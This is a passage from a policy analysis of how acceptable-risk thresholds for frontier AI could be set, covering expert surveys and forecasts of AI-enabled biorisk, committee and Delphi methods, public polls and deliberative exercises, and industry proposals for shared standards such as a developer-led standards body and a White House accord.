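*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports another survey, from August 2024, in which experts judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. One measure was a limit set by a regulator or standards body, with the developer prepared to halt immediately if a model crossed it. Between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that this would be effective, depending on the risk. These figures measure belief in the measure's effectiveness, not support for taking the decision away from companies.

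Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, developers carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Perhaps surprisingly, for at least one of the risks, only about half expected the limit to work even under those conditions. In their comments, several experts doubted that companies would halt under competitive pressure. Others thought limits would be harder to define for discrimination or harm to democracy than for weapons and infrastructure.

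Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who agreed a measure would be effective did not necessarily endorse it, because they may think it too costly. They also did not ask about the same limit when the company sets it, so their results don't show how much of the expected benefit depended on a third party setting it.

The closest comparison to the outside limit is a package of mostly internal governance measures, such as board risk committees, ethics boards and rules requiring several people to authorise a decision. Depending on the risk, 59% to 79% of experts thought this package would reduce it, a slightly higher range than for the outside limit. This suggests that many experts see value in improving how companies decide, as well as in moving decisions outside them. It does not show that internal governance is enough, since respondents could support both measures and had to assume a competent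 regulator in either case.

Before the main survey, 15 people at a conference on AI safety rated an earlier list of 37 measures. Third-party limits were among the five they rated highest, and internal ethics reviews of development and deployment decisions were among the five lowest. One participant wrote that recent events at OpenAI showed how ineffective such reviews could be. The group was too small for these ratings to be a reliable measure of expert opinion.

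The main survey was also fairly small. Of the 303 experts Uuk and colleagues invited, 76 completed it and another 29 gave up partway through. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who finished. Three of the researchers, including Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The researchers acknowledge these limits in their report, but the survey is weak evidence of what experts as a whole think.

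### How well experts estimate the risk

Any panel or regulator that sets a risk threshold needs someone to estimate how dangerous a model is. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The participants then estimated how this chance would change if AI models gained certain abilities.

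In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which models gain several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

A developer would need this kind of estimate to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. If society would tolerate a yearly risk of at most 1%, the median expert's answer implies that models with all these abilities need stronger safeguards. But half of the experts gave lower figures, and some of them might have put the risk below 1%.

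Most participants did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but later tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A developer relying on these forecasts would have scheduled its safeguards about five years too late. Still, one test result does not show that models had all the abilities in the question, or that the risk had already reached 1.5%. In its wider work on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

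In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which some novices could use AI models for laboratory work and others could not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the main series of tasks. Generalist forecasters had predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most of the forecasters and experts slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

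Models passed a demanding test years earlier than most experts expected, but helped novices less than many had feared. A threshold based only on test scores could therefore take effect before the danger is real. However, the trial used models from 2025, and later ones may help novices more.

The forecasters also estimated that a human-caused outbreak would become about twice as likely if a future trial found a stronger result, with AI making novices five times as successful. One possible reason the risk would rise less than novices' success is that laboratory skill is only one obstacle, and some outbreaks would start with accidents or with people who need no help from AI. In the invented example at the start, a fivefold rise in each group's chance of success meant a fivefold rise in the risk from those groups. If these forecasters are right, a fivefold improvement in laboratory skill would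 raise the risk of an outbreak by much less.

### How membership can change a committee's verdict

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on the long-term dangers facing humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, reports that about 170 people took part. Half were subject experts and half were superforecasters, people who had proved unusually accurate in short-term prediction contests. Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.

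AI experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Nobody can settle the disagreement by checking the outcome, because it will not be clear for decades.

Superforecasters and AI risk experts each have reasons to doubt the other's forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two, and may be worse at judging technologies with no precedent. The experts know more about AI, but people who already think it is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers. A developer's employees may have the opposite bias, since people who think the company's work is reckless are less likely to join it or stay.

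Replacing one member could change a committee's estimate enough to reverse its decision. Suppose that a committee of nine uses the median of its members' estimates, and that each member gives the typical estimate for their group. With five experts and four superforecasters, the committee would put the risk of extinction at 3%. If a superforecaster replaced one of the experts, its estimate would drop to 0.38%. If the limit were 1%, the committee would then approve a model it would otherwise have stopped. Using the mean would make the drop smaller, from 1.8% to 1.5%, but whoever chose the members could still shift the result substantially.

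Chance can have the same effect even when the selection is unbiased. If 60% of qualified experts think a model has crossed a threshold, there is a 32% chance that most members of a randomly drawn committee of five will think it has not. With 45 members, the chance falls to about 9%. A larger group represents the field better, but as the jury theorem implies, it can still be wrong if most of the field makes the same mistake.

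If OpenAI had surveyed a different 14 experts about its new biological tests, it might have chosen different thresholds. A developer can reduce this problem by choosing a mix of specialists and proven forecasters before it knows their views, and by publishing how it selected them.

### Private estimates, shared reasons and revision

In an ordinary meeting, the most senior person often speaks first and others adjust their views. Structured elicitation methods are designed to avoid this. The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Panel members first write down their estimates privately, with a range to show how unsure they are. An organiser then shows everyone the estimates and the reasons for them, usually without names. The members discuss the differences, then privately submit revised estimates.

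In the earlier example, the yearly risk of an attack depends on how many groups attempt one. The limit is 1 in 10,000, and the model adds 4 in 1,000,000 for each group. Five experts estimate the number of groups. One says 200, but explains that this includes groups that have only talked about an attack. Another mentions failed attempts the others had not heard of. All five then revise their estimates.

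| | Estimated number of groups | Added risk using the median | Added risk using the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 10, 15, 20, 50, 200 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 2.4 in 10,000 |
| Revised estimates | 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.3 in 10,000 |

With the experts' first estimates, the model passes if the committee uses the median and fails if it uses the mean. After the experts share their reasons, it fails on both. Because the choice between median and mean can decide the outcome, the committee should make it before anyone submits an estimate.

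The biological forecasts offer some evidence that sharing information brings people's estimates closer together. Once participants knew the results of the laboratory trial and each other's forecasts, the range of their risk estimates narrowed notably. But people can also converge because they do not want to stand out. Participants in the workshop at the French summit warned against groupthink in deciding which risks to cover. If the organiser keeps the first private estimates and records the reason for each change, a board or regulator can see whether members changed their estimates because of evidence or to match the group.

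Experts' reasons are valuable in themselves because other people can check them for mistakes. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025) compared public health experts with a computer model in forecasting a flu season. The experts were closer on whether one type of flu would dominate, and about as good at predicting the peak number of hospital patients. Unlike the model, they could explain their forecasts. They also gave narrower ranges, which can be a sign of overconfidence. Flu forecasters can learn from their mistakes every year, but nobody gets regular practice at predicting AI catastrophes.

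Even careful elicitation may show only that experts are very uncertain about such rare events. Raman and colleagues point out that risk estimates for rare or novel disasters may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear threshold. One of the OECD's experts suggested publishing the spread of opinion when a group disagrees, without forcing a consensus. The people responsible for a threshold could then see, for example, that a model passes on the median estimate but fails on a quarter of the individual estimates.

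A developer could use the method inside its own committee at little cost. Junior staff could give a high estimate of the risk without first having to contradict a manager, and the chief executive would see the disagreement as well as the recommendation. But the company would still choose the members and the questions. If it never asked about accidents during training, the committee would miss an incident like the one at Hugging Face, however well it discussed misuse by customers.

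Structured elicitation also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. An organiser could collect experts' opinions on that privately, share their reasons and calculate a median, but the median would only describe those experts' values.

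## What polls and public deliberation show

Experts have no special claim to know how much danger other people should live with, so the obvious alternative is to ask those people. Pollsters collect quick answers from a large sample, while organisers of deliberative exercises give a smaller group information and time to discuss it. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all sponsored or run exercises to gather public views on AI, some of which included discussion.

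### Who people think should decide

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government were in dispute over the safety of a new model, as the polling company Verasight explained in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe", and who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety.

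| | This model | Disputes in general |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 30% | 49% |
| AI company | 14% | 15% |
| No opinion or not sure | 56% | 35% |

The company option did badly on the general question, even though it included the argument that companies understand the technology better than regulators. But a majority of respondents had no opinion about the actual case, and somebody has to make that kind of decision each time a model nears a threshold.

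Other polls confirm that few people want to leave safety to developers. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults the same month, most respondents wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

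Americans do not have much faith in their government either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought it had done too little to regulate AI. Yet about two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. These doubts partly follow party lines. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. People who would trust a regulator under one president may therefore distrust it under the next, which is a reason to give its leaders fixed terms.

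When pollsters offer a shared arrangement, many people choose it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey from March and April 2025 of 2,000 American adults, who chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. This resembles the AI specialists' preference for panels with several kinds of member. However, operating a model is a different job from deciding whether it is safe. Sargent and colleagues also treat "None of the above" as having no opinion, although some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list.

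### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested several ways of asking 1,007 likely American voters about oversight of advanced AI. The institute notes that support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. A majority supported oversight in every version, so the direction of opinion seems clear, but it is less clear whether the share is closer to six in ten or eight in ten.

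Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls, reported that 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proved safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The questions differ in other ways too, but some people who support a pause probably want a slowdown and choose the closest answer available.

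Similarly, 81% of Verasight's respondents supported letting the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk" when the only options were support and opposition. Only 49% gave the government the final say when they could also say they were unsure. Since every model poses some risk, the 81% had not agreed on when the government should use this power.

A larger sample does not solve these problems. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI, enough people to keep random sampling error well under one percentage point. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, and 64% of respondents shared it, but this does not show what chance of a biological attack they would tolerate.

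### How much risk people say they would accept

An Australian survey came closer to measuring what safety threshold people want. Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% of 933 respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which he estimates carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

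These answers suggest that Australians are much more cautious than developers. They do not add up to a usable limit. If everyone answered both of the first two questions, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe. That risk is 300,000 times the risk of dying on a flight. Such people are not necessarily confused, since the 1% came with enormous benefits. "As safe as flying" may also just have meant "very safe" to them. But an official who turned the aviation answer into a number would get a very different threshold from one who used the trade-off. (Noetel, who argues for stricter regulation, paraphrases the questions in his article, so the exact wording may explain part of the difference.)

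Few people have any practice with probabilities this small. In a discussion of *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, an article about an earlier round of the survey, one contributor doubted that most people are good at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%, "myself included". Many plausible limits for AI lie in that range, including the invented limit of 1 in 10,000 used earlier. Someone who finds 1 in 10,000 tolerable may say the same about 1 in 1,000, because both sound like "almost never", even though the second would permit ten times as many disasters.

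The format of a survey can also determine the result. On a slider that moves in steps of 1%, the lowest answer above zero is 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000. Careless answers can distort the average. Suppose 99 people would tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and one person types 10% by mistake. The average is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times what the other 99 would tolerate. The median would still be 1 in 1,000,000, but it does not help if most people misunderstood the question in the same way.

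Polls are therefore fairly good evidence about whom people trust, which people can judge without technical knowledge, but poor evidence about whether the limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Respondents have seldom thought about the number before, and they have a few seconds to weigh it against benefits that nobody has explained. Deliberation is meant to provide that explanation and time to consider it.

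### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, worked with OpenAI to survey a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans on the risks of AI. A website showed participants two concerns at a time and asked which mattered more, and they could add their own. Relying too heavily on a technology that people do not understand ranked high, and participants generally favoured regulation.

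The ranking did not bind OpenAI. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, published a few months later, tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act autonomously, but not overreliance. OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave it out, because the framework was about catastrophes and overreliance usually does its damage gradually. A ranking is also limited because people can agree that one danger is worse than another while finding both tolerable, or neither.

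Anthropic went further in the same year by training a model on the public's answers. Its chatbot, Claude, learns partly from a "constitution", a written list of principles for good behaviour. For the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans already somewhat familiar with AI. Participants voted on principles and proposed new ones through Polis, software that finds statements on which different groups of voters agree. They contributed more than 1,100 statements, but voted on an average of only about 34 each and did not discuss them with one another.

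Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and turned the popular statements into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with the company's own constitution. The public's version emphasized objectivity and making AI accessible to people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. A small model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. This is the clearest case of a public exercise changing a developer's product, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

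Meta's Community Forum on generative AI involved much more discussion. In October 2023 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, chosen to resemble their countries' populations. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. The organisers surveyed them before and after the discussions. Most participants in each country thought that chatbots could behave in a humanlike way and use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. Meta used the results as advice.

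A later Meta forum dealt with AI agents and included people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In 2025 the Stanford lab set up another forum on agents for several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. These forums show that ordinary people in different countries can discuss the design of an AI product, but the organisers did not ask them when a company should refuse to release one.

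In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme also gave ten teams $100,000 each to run experiments in public decision-making. One team asked roughly 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot in situations such as a user asking for advice about an abortion. OpenAI had said at the outset that the experiments would not be binding, at least for the time being. It later reported that people's views could change often, sometimes from one day to the next, and that some groups were hard to reach online. If views on how a chatbot should respond can change that quickly, a single afternoon's discussion is a weak basis for setting a safety threshold meant to prevent mass deaths.

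In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a larger exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec would recommend. The two mostly matched, and OpenAI changed the document in some places where they did not. It declined or postponed other suggestions, for example on political content tailored to individual users, and explained why, so outsiders could at least see where the company and the participants differed.

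### What these exercises did not ask

These exercises measured the public's priorities, its values and its preferences about how a chatbot should behave. None of them set a safety threshold or gave participants the power to bind a developer. The table pairs each task with a question about thresholds that the organisers could have asked.

| Exercise | What participants judged | A threshold question on a similar subject |
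|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI | Which risks of AI matter most | How likely may the worst of these risks become? |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which principles a chatbot should follow | Which abilities should no developer create, whatever the safeguards? |
| Meta's Community Forum | How chatbots should treat their users | How sure must a company be of its safeguards before a release? |
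| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise | Which of several answers is best | How much useful help should a model refuse in order to prevent one attack? |

The questions in the right-hand column are harder, partly because people cannot try out the options. Participants can read two chatbot answers and pick the one they prefer, but they cannot compare living under a 1 in 10,000 risk with living under a 1 in 100,000 risk. An assembly on thresholds would therefore depend more on its briefing than any of these exercises did.

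No citizens' assembly of 2025 or 2026 is known to have recommended an acceptable level of catastrophic risk from AI or decided whether a developer could release a model. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries took part in a three-month panel on democratic resilience, but AI was one of many topics, alongside social media, education and inequality, as The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reported. The panel gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which the Commission said would "inform" its work.

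There is only indirect evidence that a deliberative assembly could set a sensible safety threshold. NICE's Citizens Council worked through hard questions about whose treatment the NHS should pay for, although NICE never asked its members to choose the price range. The AI exercises suggest that organisers can recruit a varied group and get usable answers within weeks. No one has tested whether such a group could agree on a number, or whether a second group would choose a similar one.

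### Who writes the question and the briefing

A developer that sponsors a public consultation can avoid the questions it does not want answered. OpenAI asked the public how its models should respond to requests, but not whether it should have released Astra. The answers can still be honest, but the company decided in advance which of its decisions the public could influence.

Choosing the briefing gives an organiser even more influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard University event in March 2026 about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction or severely disempower humanity was 70%. Superforecasters had put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The two estimates cover slightly different outcomes, and the people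 surveyed had chosen to attend, so the event may have changed few minds. But an organiser who recruited from that audience and used the book as a briefing would probably get a very strict threshold, while a developer that recruited its own enthusiastic customers and had its own engineers brief them would probably get a lax one.

An independent organiser, such as a university or a parliament's research office, would reduce this problem. It should recruit by random invitation and select from those who accept, so that participants match the population in age, income, education and attitudes to AI. Specialists who disagree about the danger should write the briefing together and mark the points they could not settle. Participants should also be able to call other witnesses. If a developer pays, it should commit the money before the first meeting, as Meta did with the trust for its Oversight Board.

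The organiser could also run two assemblies at the same time, with the same evidence but different members and moderators. If one settled on 1 in 10,000 and the other on 1 in 12,000, officials could have some confidence in the result. If the other chose 1 in 1,000,000, officials would know that the number depended heavily on chance or on who led the discussion.

### Asking only about acceptable risk

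An assembly would do better with a narrow question about how much risk is acceptable, leaving the tests to specialists. Its members would need to hear about both the danger and what people would lose if developers held the model back.

Small probabilities are hard to grasp, so the briefing should express each one in several ways. Take an attack that would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. That is an average of ten deaths a year, which sounds small beside road accidents. It is also about a 1% chance of losing a city's population within a century. Both are correct, and an organiser who gave only one would push participants towards an answer.

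Participants could then judge concrete cases before anyone asked them for a number. They could say, for example, whether they would allow a model that speeds up cancer research if it added this risk, and whether they would still allow it if the risk were ten times higher or if a year's delay would remove most of it. The point at which most of them changed their answer would suggest a limit. Officials could also learn from their reasons whether they were worried about the number of deaths, the lack of consent or the chance of losing control permanently.

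Some participants might reject the whole approach and say that no company should take such risks for profit. The organiser should let them recommend this, even if the question is only how much risk is acceptable, and should publish minority views, as Warnock's committee did.

### Making someone answer

Even a well-run assembly may have no effect. The European Commission promised only that its panel's proposals would inform its work, and it could keep that promise by reading them and rejecting every one. The responsible minister could make an assembly's proposals harder to ignore by publicly promising, before it met, to adopt its limit within 90 days or explain to parliament why not. If developers could not release models that exceeded the proposed limit until the minister responded, they would want a quick answer.

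Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests using the government's spending power. In his plan, 100 randomly chosen Americans would get a three-month briefing on AI and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions from proposals by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

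The plan covers how models behave rather than how dangerous they may become, but a government could attach a risk limit to its contracts in the same way. This would give citizens real influence without legally binding every company to their decision. Its weak point is that experts from government and industry would compile the briefing. A developer with little government business could also ignore the limit, and citizens would still bear the risk from its models.

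### People outside the country

An American assembly could fairly represent Americans and still leave out most of the people at risk. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue that the power to shape AI lies at the global level, so the public should have a voice there too. They support a permanent global assembly, which its founders were then setting up to focus first on climate change.

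If the 100 members of a global assembly were drawn in proportion to the world's population, about four would be Americans, although several of the leading developers are based in the United States. The American government would be unlikely to let the other 96 decide what those companies may release. A national assembly would have a government that could enforce its limit, but no mandate from people in other countries.

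As a workable compromise, several countries could hold assemblies with the same questions and briefing, translated and checked by local experts. Each government would answer to its own citizens, and all of them could compare the limits their assemblies chose. If assemblies in Brazil, Germany and India all chose a much lower limit on risk than the American one, American officials would at least have to explain why people in those countries should bear the extra risk.

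## Plans for common thresholds across developers

Even if a government or an assembly settled on an acceptable level of risk, a developer that was alone in respecting it could lose customers and staff to rivals that ignored it. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for dropping its promise to pause. Companies and officials therefore spent much of 2026 working on shared rules for all frontier developers.

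### Why caution is hard to keep up alone

An invented example shows the difficulty. Developers A and B compete for $20 billion in profit. Each can release its next model now or spend six months on safeguards first. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one rushes, it gets $15 billion and the other gets $5 billion. But each rushed release might cause an accident, followed by lawsuits and a backlash against the whole industry. Suppose this risk costs each company an average of $3 billion per rushed release, no matter which company made it.

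| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: $10 billion, B: $10 billion | A: $2 billion, B: $12 billion |
| A rushes | A: $12 billion, B: $2 billion | A: $4 billion, B: $4 billion |

A earns $2 billion more by rushing than by waiting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush, and each earns $4 billion instead of the $10 billion it would have earned if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures leave out any harm to the public, so society has even more to gain from an agreement than the companies do.

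Real developers face this choice again with every model, which can make cooperation easier. Each can stay careful as long as the other does, and threaten to drop its precautions if the other cheats. But this only works if they can see what the other is doing and care about later rounds. A developer has little reason to care about later rounds if it expects whichever company automates AI research first to stay ahead for good.

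Amodei believes that competition can also push companies towards safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This kind of pressure probably works for measures that cost little, such as publishing test results. It is less likely to persuade a company to give up several months of sales.

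### What a common threshold needs

In the example, an agreement to wait will hold only if breaking it costs more than the $2 billion a company gains by rushing. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $4 billion. If they catch 90%, about $2.2 billion is enough. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not change either company's decision, even if the state caught every violation, but an order to withdraw the model might.

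Inspectors also need a shared measure to tell when a company has exceeded a threshold. An agreement that no company may pass OpenAI's "Critical" level without permission would be hard to apply to Anthropic, which doesn't use OpenAI's levels. Inspectors also need a way to verify what companies do in private. Outsiders can see a release but not a training run, so a company could break a limit on training for months before anyone noticed.

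A common threshold can also make a careful developer less careful. If one company would stop at a threefold increase in a terrorist group's chance of success and another only at a sixfold increase, they may agree on sixfold because the second will not sign anything stricter. The first may then loosen its own rule to match. To avoid this, the agreement could set a minimum standard and require companies to keep any stricter promises they have already made.

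### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers can already discuss common thresholds through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes reports on testing and safety frameworks, and its members use it to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

The Forum's 2025 paper compared thresholds based on compute, capability and risk, and helped give the companies a common vocabulary. But the Forum has not set a threshold that all its members must respect, and it cannot inspect or punish them. Its technical work could still make it easier to agree on a common threshold. If members used the same test to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, a regulator could choose one level for all of them without first reconciling different tests.

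### A standards body without the government

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, proposed a stronger option, a standards body backed by the US government. It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Hassabis gave up his management role in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind. In December he said deep questions about the impact of AI "cannot be left to technologists alone", The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported.

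On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Ten days later the body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but no government role. Stan reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

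The body would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It might also test models itself. The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be its chief executive, and contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It had apparently not launched by early December.

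ETV Bharat describes the body's main task as setting practical benchmarks for the safety commitments that the three companies have already made in public. Outsiders could then compare the companies and see which had kept their commitments. But the benchmarks would not show whether those commitments were strict enough, and if all three companies tolerate too much risk, their shared standard could also allow too much.

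Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. His approach would spare Meta from following rules that its competitors wrote. It also would not change the situation of the two developers in the example.

Nvidia sells chips to most of the large developers, so it has its own reasons to dislike limits on training. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, more than a year before the plan, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accused Amodei of thinking that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang argued that companies should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said that only Anthropic should build AI.

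Common standards create a particular problem for developers of open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. After releasing a model, these developers cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, so they could not comply if the Standards Authority required either. Supporters of open models would call such a requirement unfair, since independent researchers can study an open model more thoroughly than a closed one. But users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so a standards body cannot simply exempt open models. The body could set a lower capability threshold for open release and let open developers help decide where it should lie.

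### What FINRA and INPO have behind them

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves most of FINRA's new rules after inviting public comment, inspects the organisation and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Supervision gives outsiders a way to change bad rules and firms a way to challenge unfair penalties, although it doesn't guarantee good results. Neither FINRA nor the SEC discovered Bernard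 Madoff's enormous fraud in time.

A Standards Authority without government oversight would lack the features that make FINRA's rules hard to ignore. A developer that disliked a threshold could leave the Authority and keep selling its models.

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit each plant about every two years, and INPO grades it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the companies' chief executives, who can see which of their peers are doing badly. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

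The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other", because a disaster at one plant could close them all. Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made major changes only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO works partly because the NRC has the power to order a shutdown, which INPO lacks.

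AI developers may also depend on each other's safety, since a catastrophe involving one company's model could bring strict laws for everyone. But electricity companies mostly served separate regions and lost little by sharing what they had learned, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. A useful safety report from one can show the other how it trains its models. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would need inspectors who did not work for competitors. It would also need to publish more than INPO does, because AI has no equivalent of the government inspectors that people near a nuclear plant can rely on.

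### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to go slower can also be illegal. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not always a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful.

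Courts would probably treat a common safety test more leniently than a promise not to train larger models before next summer, which looks more like an agreement to limit production. OpenAI writes that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If the three leading developers agreed on when each could release its next model, customers might pay more for older ones, and the companies could justify the agreement as a safety measure.

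Companies can also use standards bodies to exclude competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a private association might approve plastic pipes in its model safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court later ruled that the largest steel pipe maker could not claim immunity from antitrust law. A standards authority for AI could face the same kind of lawsuit if its founders wrote a threshold that a rival's open model could never meet.

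Government supervision would also reduce the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. When the Standards Authority lost its federal role, it lost a possible source of legal protection as well as a way to enforce its rules. The companies could still ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge their plan, or ask Congress for a narrow exemption. The simplest solution would be for a regulator to set the limit, since companies do not form a cartel by obeying the same law.

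### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after reports of the Standards Authority, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

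Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially those relevant to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator will assess them. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

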